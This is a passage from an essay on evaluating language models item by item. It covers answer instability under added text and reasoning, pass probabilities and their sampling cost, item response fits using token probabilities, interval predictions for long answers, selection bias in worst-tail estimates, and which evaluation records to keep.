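Totals don't always hold steady when the context changes. In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that performance fell considerably on three of four benchmarks when the conversation included simulated users and misleading hints.

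### How much of this survives reasoning

For the figures in the table, six of the eight models ran with no reasoning before the answer. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran at the lowest reasoning setting because their reasoning can't be turned off.

In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 and opened with "A. 19" both with and without the invented words. Without them, it then calculated 20 and switched to the right option, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept its first answer. Of the new mistakes on MMLU-Pro that a language model labelled for the team, 62% were calculation errors.

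When no text was added, low reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.9%. Low effort also sharply reduced item instability and worst-tail degradation. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step had a similar effect, cutting worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA Diamond. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, it fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning can't correct a fact the model recalls wrongly.

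So the 26.2 points for GPT-5.4 are a poor guide to a system that reasons before it answers. Xu and Wu's results for version upgrades are more relevant to such a system, because they found those changes at medium reasoning effort.

### Are the same items unstable for every model?

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the same questions are fragile for every model, which would have let an evaluator identify them once and monitor them. For each pair of models, they correlated the changes Δᵢ across questions, and the mean correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise can't explain a correlation that low. Changes measured on two halves of the same model's answers correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro, and by their calculation a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

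Alam (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *What the Window Does Not Contain*. He asked models questions about extracts from venture-financing documents, such as who gets paid first when a company is sold. Each of 12 model configurations answered 427 questions 20 times, and a question counted as unstable if the 20 answers were not all the same. He then compared the ten larger configurations in pairs, counting how many of one's five least stable questions were among the other's ten least stable. Across all 90 ordered pairs, he found 84 matches, 8.9 times the 9.4 expected by chance.

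Part of the contrast comes from how the two papers express overlap. Zhang and colleagues also compared the most-affected tenth of the questions between models. Their overlap measure was 0.09, against 0.05 by chance, which means that two lists of 50 questions shared about eight questions instead of five, or about 17% of each list. The average in Alam's data was nearly the same, at 19%. But chance gives 10% for Zhang's longer lists and about 2% for Alam's shorter ones, so a ratio to chance can be much higher with short lists. Alam's overlap is still larger after allowing for chance, but by far less than the gap between 8.9 and zero.

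Alam measures how much a model's answers vary when nothing changes, while Zhang and colleagues measure how far, and in which direction, the pass probability moves when something does. A question whose pass probability stays at 0.5 is very unstable by Alam's measure, but its Δᵢ is 0. Alam makes the same distinction about Cacioli's correlation of 0.11, which also concerns directional changes.

Two models' changes can have a correlation of zero even when the added text affects the same questions in both, because the changes can differ in direction. Suppose the text changes four questions by +40, +40, −40 and −40 points for one model, and by +40, −40, +40 and −40 for another, and doesn't change the rest. The correlation is exactly 0. Something like this may be happening in the real data. A model's uncertainty about a question, measured without added text, had a correlation of 0.21 with the squared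 size of the change and almost none with its direction. Noise in the estimates limits the first correlation to about 0.43, so 0.21 is about half the highest value it could reach.

Difficulty probably contributes to the overlap as well. A model's results can't vary on a question it always gets right, so if the same questions are hard for two models, their results will tend to vary on the same ones. Alam tried to rule this out by comparing only questions of similar difficulty, and the overlap was still 5.6 times what chance would produce. But 407 of the 425 questions in the comparison fell within his range of similar difficulty, so the restriction can't have removed much of the variation in difficulty.

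A clause that allows two readings could also make every model's answers vary. Alam removed seven questions for such ambiguity and 36 more that had failed a check on their supporting evidence, mostly because the quotation was missing from the extract. Removing those 36 lowered the overlap from 11.0 to 8.9 times chance. Other ambiguous questions may remain, since one person wrote all the reference answers and nobody checked them independently. Zhang and colleagues found no link between ambiguity and the changes in GPT-5.4, but they didn't test whether ambiguous questions get more varied answers.

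Some of the shared instability may come from how providers run the models rather than from the models themselves. The unstable items overlapped by 57% among the three configurations that Alam reached directly through their developers, and by 15% among those he reached through a commercial routing service. This is weak evidence because there were only three direct configurations.

The difference in measures is the most convincing explanation because it allows both results to be true. Models would overlap partly in which questions they answer with low certainty, but hardly at all in the direction a disturbance changes their results. Correlating the sizes of the changes without their signs would test this on the data Zhang and colleagues have released. If this explanation holds, other models' results can help an evaluator choose which items to retest after an upgrade, but can't predict whether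 results on those items will improve or worsen.

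## Which item-level quantity should an evaluation predict and report?

An evaluator who retests items after an upgrade should choose what to record about each one based on how the result will be used. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer refund requests. A clerk about to send a reply needs to know whether that reply is right. The manager who decides which kinds of request to automate needs to know how often the model gets each kind right and, when a new version comes out, which of those rates will fall. Some mistakes, such as refunding a large sum to the wrong customer, cost far more than others.

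| Quantity for each item | Decision it serves | What the evaluator has to collect |
|---|---|---|
| One right-or-wrong answer | Whether to use this answer or check it first | One marked answer |
| Pass probability | Whether to leave this kind of task to the model | Repeated answers under the same settings |
| Probability given to the right answer | Whether a model in training is improving | The model's own probabilities for each option |
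| Graded score with an interval | Whether to use, revise or discard a long answer | Detailed marks for some past answers |
| Change in pass probability | Whether to switch versions or alter a prompt | Repeated answers under both conditions |
| Expected loss on the riskiest items | Whether the system is safe enough to use | Pass probabilities and the cost of each kind of failure |

Pass probability is the best default. An evaluator can use it to calculate the chance of at least one success in several tries, the change between two versions and, if the loss from each outcome is known, the expected loss. A single right-or-wrong answer isn't enough to calculate any of these.

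The clerk will see only one answer, so the evaluation should still predict whether that answer is correct. It should give the prediction as a probability and score it with the Brier score. Users differ in how many errors they tolerate, and a probability for each answer lets them set their own cut-offs for accepting answers, as in an accuracy-rejection curve.

### What repeated answers cost

If a model has pass probability p on an item and gives n independent answers, the standard error of the estimated pass probability is

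√(p(1 − p) / n).

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 with 10 answers and 0.07 with 50. The standard error of a change between two conditions is √2 times as large, because both estimates are noisy.

| Answers per item and condition | Standard error of the pass probability (points) | Standard error of the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 20 | 11 | 16 |
| 50 | 7 | 10 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 5 |

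Estimating the success rate takes fewer answers on items that the model nearly always solves. At p = 0.95, ten answers give a standard error of 7 points, the same as 50 answers at p = 0.5. But rare failures are hard to rule out. Even if a model answers correctly 50 times out of 50, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate is nearly 6%. A shop that gets 1,000 such requests a month could therefore see almost 60 mistakes a month.

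One way to save money is to ask every item five times, then keep asking only those that get mixed results. This finds the very uncertain items, but it would miss most items with a pass probability of 0.9, because the model answers such an item correctly all five times 59% of the time.

Repeating questions is also a poor way to estimate the total. Suppose a model solves 70% of a large benchmark, and its pass probability p varies across items with a variance of 0.06 and a mean p(1 − p) of 0.15. With 500 answers, an evaluator could ask 500 random questions once each, which gives the total a standard error of 2.0 points. Asking 50 random questions ten times each gives 3.9 points, because the 50 questions may be unusually easy or hard and repeating them doesn't correct for that. So an evaluator who can collect only a fixed number of answers has to decide whether the total or the individual items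 matter more.

### Reading the probability directly

With some models, an evaluator can see the probability given to each option on a multiple-choice question. If the right option gets 0.6, one reading gives that number, while a sampled answer is only right or wrong. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fit the two-parameter formula from item response theory to both kinds of data at once. They call this a fractional-response method because a response can be any number from 0 to 1.

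Let μ be the chance of success that the formula gives a model on an item, and let q be the observed response, either a probability or a 0 or 1. The method looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that minimise the sum of

−[q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)].

This is the usual way to fit the formula to 0s and 1s. It also works for fractions, because a small change in the formula's input changes each term in proportion to μ − q. The fit therefore balances overestimates against underestimates, whether q is a fraction or a 0 or 1. The method assumes that both kinds of response have the same expected value for a given model and item.

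Under that assumption, a probability q is never noisier than a right-or-wrong answer with the same mean μ. Since q lies between 0 and 1, q² can't exceed q, so the variance of q is at most μ(1 − μ), the variance of the right-or-wrong answer scored as 0 or 1.

In simulations with 100 models and 100 items, estimates of the models' abilities and the items' properties were closest to the true values when they used only probabilities, and furthest when they used right-or-wrong answers. When the data began with right-or-wrong answers from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 more models reduced the errors in the item properties slightly more than adding right-or-wrong answers from another 100.

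The size of that advantage depends on how much noise Takayama and Shimizu put into the simulated probabilities. When the mean probability is 0.5, their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.5 for a right-or-wrong answer, so one probability carries as much information as about 20 answers. They based the noise on studies of how token probabilities vary between repeated runs. But a real model also departs from the fitted curve because it does better on some topics than others, and averaging repeated measurements of its probabilities doesn't remove those differences. The advantage may therefore be smaller in practice.

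They applied the joint method to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had published probabilities for 6,487 models, and Stanford's evaluation project HELM had published right-or-wrong results for 79. Only 22 models were in both sets. The joint method puts early versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had only right-or-wrong results, on the same scale as the thousands of open models.

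Takayama and Shimizu held the item properties fixed and compared the typical standard errors of the estimated abilities for the 22 models with both kinds of data. The errors are in units of the standard deviation of ability among the leaderboard's models.

| Data used | Typical standard error of ability |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.126 |
| Right-or-wrong answers | 0.502 |
| Both | 0.175 |

A few subjects with very large errors raise the middle figure. For the median subject, the error from right-or-wrong answers was 3.2 times the error from probabilities. An evaluator with only right-or-wrong answers would need about ten times as many items to get an equally small error.

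Adding the right-or-wrong answers to the probabilities made the estimates less precise, because the method gives every response equal weight. A simple average of two independent estimates with standard errors of 0.126 and 0.502 has a standard error of 0.26. Weighting each estimate in proportion to its precision lowers the standard error to 0.12, slightly better than using the probabilities alone. Takayama and Shimizu leave such weighting to future work.

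A more serious problem is that the two kinds of response may measure different things. Suppose the right option gets a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones get 0.2 each. An answer drawn at random from these probabilities is right 40% of the time, but the top option is right every time. HELM sets the temperature to zero, so it records the top option. For the 22 shared models, its accuracies were systematically higher than the average probabilities on the leaderboard. When the two researchers replaced the leaderboard's probabilities with its top options, the accuracies came much closer to HELM's. Without this step, someone who combined the two sources would estimate higher abilities for some models partly because of how their answers were recorded.

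Probabilities suit developers, who have full access to their own models and want to follow small improvements during training. They also suit forecasting, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that the log probability of the right option followed training compute much more closely than right-or-wrong results did. Most users of commercial models can't use probabilities, because many providers don't reveal them and, when a model reasons before answering, the probability of the final option depends on the reasoning it has just written. The evaluator has to collect repeated answers instead.

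### Graded scores for long answers

A summary or a computer program can be partly right, so a single pass probability describes its result poorly. A prediction of 0.7 could mean a 70% chance of a perfect answer, or near certainty that the answer deserves 70% of the marks. A user who needs a flawless answer would check both, but one who needs only a rough draft would accept the second and might reject the first. Reporting an interval for the score distinguishes the two cases, because the interval would run from 0 to 1 in the first and stay close to 0.7 in the second.

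*Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) predicts such scores, each with a 95% interval. A Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters generated the answers for 11 sets of tasks, including summaries, translations, code and long answers to questions. Unlike an assessor, the predictor runs after the model has answered. It takes the question and the answer as input, but not the reference answer that the grader uses.

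Most of their predictors use either how closely three answers to the same question agree or the model's stated confidence. A random forest, a standard regression method, learns from marked examples how that signal relates to the score. The typical error, averaged over all tasks and ways of scoring, was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the best measure of agreement and 0.15 with stated confidence. Asking the language model to predict the score directly from a few examples gave a larger error, at least 0.22.

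These errors are hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, always predicting the average would give an error of 0.15. Hsu and colleagues don't report that baseline. They do note that for the summary ratings, both errors and correlations were low because nearly all the summaries got similar ratings.

The same doubt applies to their finding that 16 marked examples are enough. A predictor that learns only the average also needs few examples. With 16, its expected error is only about 3% above what it would be with unlimited data. So if the error levels off quickly, we can't tell whether the predictor has learned a lot or almost nothing. Reporting the error next to that of the constant prediction would let us tell, just as a Brier score needs the baseline q(1 − q) for comparison.

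The intervals were mostly too narrow. With the best measure of agreement, the 95% intervals contained the true score only about 79% of the time. With stated confidence, they contained it 6% of the time when the model stated its confidence along with the answer, and 16% when it did so afterwards. Hsu and colleagues attribute much of this to the random forest. Another regression method came closer to 95% but did worse on their other measures. Anyone who reports an interval should also report how often such intervals have contained the true score on past answers.

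The agreement signal can flag a question as difficult, but it also can't show which of the three answers is best, because all three get the same value. A user who wants to pick one needs a signal that differs between answers.

### Three states behind the same total

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that separate studies often can't be combined to justify a decision about using a model from its benchmark score. Even when each study is sound, this happens because one doesn't supply what the next one needs, as can be the case when a report publishes only a total. His example has 100 items under two conditions, such as an old and a new version of a model, and measures the harm done by the model's result as a loss from 0 to 1.

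| State | Change in total | Item instability | Worst-tail degradation | Expected loss on the ten riskiest items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | low |
| B: 50 items gain 20 points and 50 lose 20 | 0 | 20 points | 20 points | not specified |
| C: nothing moves, but ten items fail badly in both conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Item instability separates A from B, which is what a company needs when deciding whether to upgrade. But neither it nor any other measure of change separates A from C, because an upgrade from one dangerous version to an equally dangerous one would pass every test for change. A company deciding whether to use the model at all needs to tell A from C, so it must look at the losses themselves.

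Reynolds then tested whether estimates from a limited number of answers can separate change from risk. He simulated state C, where the true worst-tail degradation was 0 and the true expected loss on the riskiest tenth of items was 0.80. The estimates were 0.0013 and 0.7911. The second is slightly too low, probably because a noisy ranking sometimes puts a safer item among the riskiest.

The result follows largely from the definitions, because an item whose probability stays the same contributes nothing to change, however bad the item is. Reynolds himself says that the test checks the estimation methods and isn't evidence of how often state C occurs in practice.

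For state B, he does give real data, from experiments in which Zhang and colleagues put irrelevant text before benchmark questions. Across their 32 combinations of model and benchmark, he reports a median absolute change in the total of 0.0068 and a median item instability of 0.0678. The second figure almost certainly includes the noise from asking each question only 20 times per condition, because the original paper's median instability is about 0.0675 before adjusting for noise. After adjustment it is only about 0.04, so the typical item moved about six times as much as the total, rather than ten times. The data are still a good example of state B, but a less extreme one.

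### Measuring loss on the riskiest items

An evaluator calculates the expected loss on an item by multiplying the chance of each kind of failure by the loss it would cause, then adding the results. If a model sends a rude reply 10% of the time, with a loss of 0.1, and refunds the wrong person 2% of the time, with a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. The second failure is a fifth as likely as the first but accounts for two thirds of the expected loss. A benchmark's developer usually can't supply the loss for each failure, because it depends on who uses the model and who checks its work.

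The "riskiest items" can mean those with the highest expected loss or those that turned out worst in a particular run, and Reynolds warns against confusing the two. Suppose each of 100 items has a 10% chance of failing, with a loss of 1 if it fails. About ten items will fail in a single run. Each has a loss of 1 in that run, but its expected loss is 0.1, the same as for the items that passed. The run therefore gives no reason to treat the failed items differently next time.

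Some failures are so bad that good results elsewhere can't make up for them. Reynolds gives a hypothetical example of a law firm that uses an AI system to draft memos, which lawyers then review. The firm requires a serious-defect rate below 3% in the reviewed memos and requires every citation to lead to a source. It tests 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get.

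Of the 200 memos of the first kind, one is defective, and the upper 95% limit on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the system passes. Of the 200 memos of the second kind, 18 are defective and two contain dead citations, so it fails. If the firm had pooled the results, it would have found a defect rate of 4.75% and might have rejected the system for both kinds. When irrelevant cases are added to the search results, two of the 200 memos of the first kind are defective, the upper limit rises to 3.11%, and the result is inconclusive. Because one extra defect can change the verdict, it takes many tests to support a claim about rare failures. Even with no defects, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

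### Why the worst items look worse than they are

An evaluator who looks for the worst-affected items picks them partly for bad luck. Suppose a change to a prompt has no effect, the model has a pass probability of 0.5 on every item, and the evaluator collects 20 answers per item before and after. The standard error of each measured change is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.158.

The measured changes therefore form a rough bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The lowest tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations below its centre, so the worst tenth of the items appear to fall by 1.75 × 15.8, or about 28 points, although nothing has changed. With 10 answers per condition, the apparent fall is 39 points, and with 50 it is still 18.

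Adding items doesn't help, because the evaluator also picks more items. The noise in real data is usually smaller, since models get many items right every time or wrong every time.

The remedy is to pick the items with one set of answers and measure them with another. With 20 answers per condition, the evaluator selects the 10% of items whose scores fell most in the first ten answers, then measures how far the same items fell in the other ten. Bad luck in the first half does not affect the second, so if nothing has changed, the measured fall averages zero. To use all the data, the evaluator can swap the halves and average the two results. Zhang and colleagues did this for 200 random splits of the answers.

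This gives an unbiased estimate of the average change in the items picked, but those items may not be the ones that really fell most. In another made-up benchmark of 100 items, ten fall from 0.7 to 0.3 and the rest stay at 0.5. With ten answers per half, noise puts some of the unchanged items in the worst tenth, and the evaluator finds only five or six of the ten that fell.

| Estimate of the fall in the worst tenth | No item changes | Ten items fall by 40 points |
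|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 40 |
| Same 20 answers pick and measure | 28 | about 44 |
| One half picks, the other measures | 0 | about 22 |

So splitting prevents a false alarm in the first case but misses almost half of the real drop in the second. In general, the unsplit estimate is on average at least as high as the true value, because it uses the group that looks worst in the noisy data. The split estimate is on average no higher than the true value, because no group of that size can have a larger true drop than the true worst tenth.

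An evaluator should therefore report both the split and unsplit estimates. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the true fall in the worst tenth is probably between the split estimate of 29.0 points and the unsplit estimate of 36.8. Collecting more answers per item brings the two estimates closer together.

The same problem affects any list of best or worst items, including those with the highest expected loss or the greatest improvement. A statistical model can instead pull each item's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the item has been answered only a few times. This uses all the answers at once, but the estimates then depend on the model's assumptions about how items differ.

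### Which records to keep

An evaluator can't split the answers afterwards if the report contains only pass rates, or calculate instability if it contains only a total. Reynolds lists what a developer should keep: item identifiers, every answer and its score, groups of related items, prompts and tools, the grader's decisions, and the exact model version. He also wants a record of which answers are repeats, because 20 answers to one question shouldn't be counted as evidence about 20 questions.

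Identifiers let someone match the results of two versions. Groups matter because a model tends to pass or fail items made from the same template together, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated items. The grader's decisions show whether a failure was serious or only a matter of formatting, as with much of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss on IFBench. Reynolds adds that in safety tests, a bare "fail" may mean that the model lacked the ability, its instructions conflicted, the policy was unclear or the grader was inconsistent.

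Item records also let other people calculate a score for their own purpose. *ONEBench to Test Them All* proposes that users select the items in its pool relevant to an ability they care about and rank models on those. Given the made-up matrix from the start, someone whose work resembles items 2 and 4 would choose model A, and someone whose work resembles items 5 and 6 would choose model B.

A score on a selection of items is less precise than a score on the whole pool. If only 40 items in a pool of 1,000 are relevant and a model solves 70% of them, its score has a standard error of about 7 points. Anyone who selects items after seeing the results can also make almost any model come first, so users should write down their selection rule before they look at the scores.

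Evaluators can publish an identifier and a score for each answer while keeping the questions secret. This addresses the usual objection to publishing item records, which is that developers may train on public questions and answers, deliberately or not, and later scores then measure memory. Most of the calculations described here need only the identifiers and scores, so other researchers could still measure instability, compare versions and fit item response models. They couldn't train an assessor on the text or look for wrong answer keys, so a benchmark's owner might release the text of a small random share of the items and replace them with new ones.

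Privacy is a harder problem when the items come from patients, clients or customers, because even a short description can identify someone. A company may also own the questions or the answers. Reynolds replies that the records don't have to be public. An independent auditor could examine them, or researchers could run their calculations in a secure environment and take away only the results. These options cost more than publishing a file, and an audit requires trust in the auditor, but someone outside the company needs to be able to check its claim, and a total alone doesn't allow that.

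Generating a model's answers costs far more than storing them. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues collected 20,000 answers of about 135 tokens each, or roughly 11 megabytes of text. Half of the answers came after 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text, so the model had to read about 100 million tokens for one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues name this cost as a problem for future work on measures of the worst-affected items.

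An evaluator with a small budget can estimate the mean of p(1 − p) by asking every question twice. Two independent answers to an item differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), so the estimate is half the share of items on which they differ. If the answers differ on 150 of 500 items, the estimate is 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.01. Two answers per item are too few to identify the unstable items, but 0.15 estimates the lowest expected Brier score that any predictor of single answers could achieve on that benchmark.
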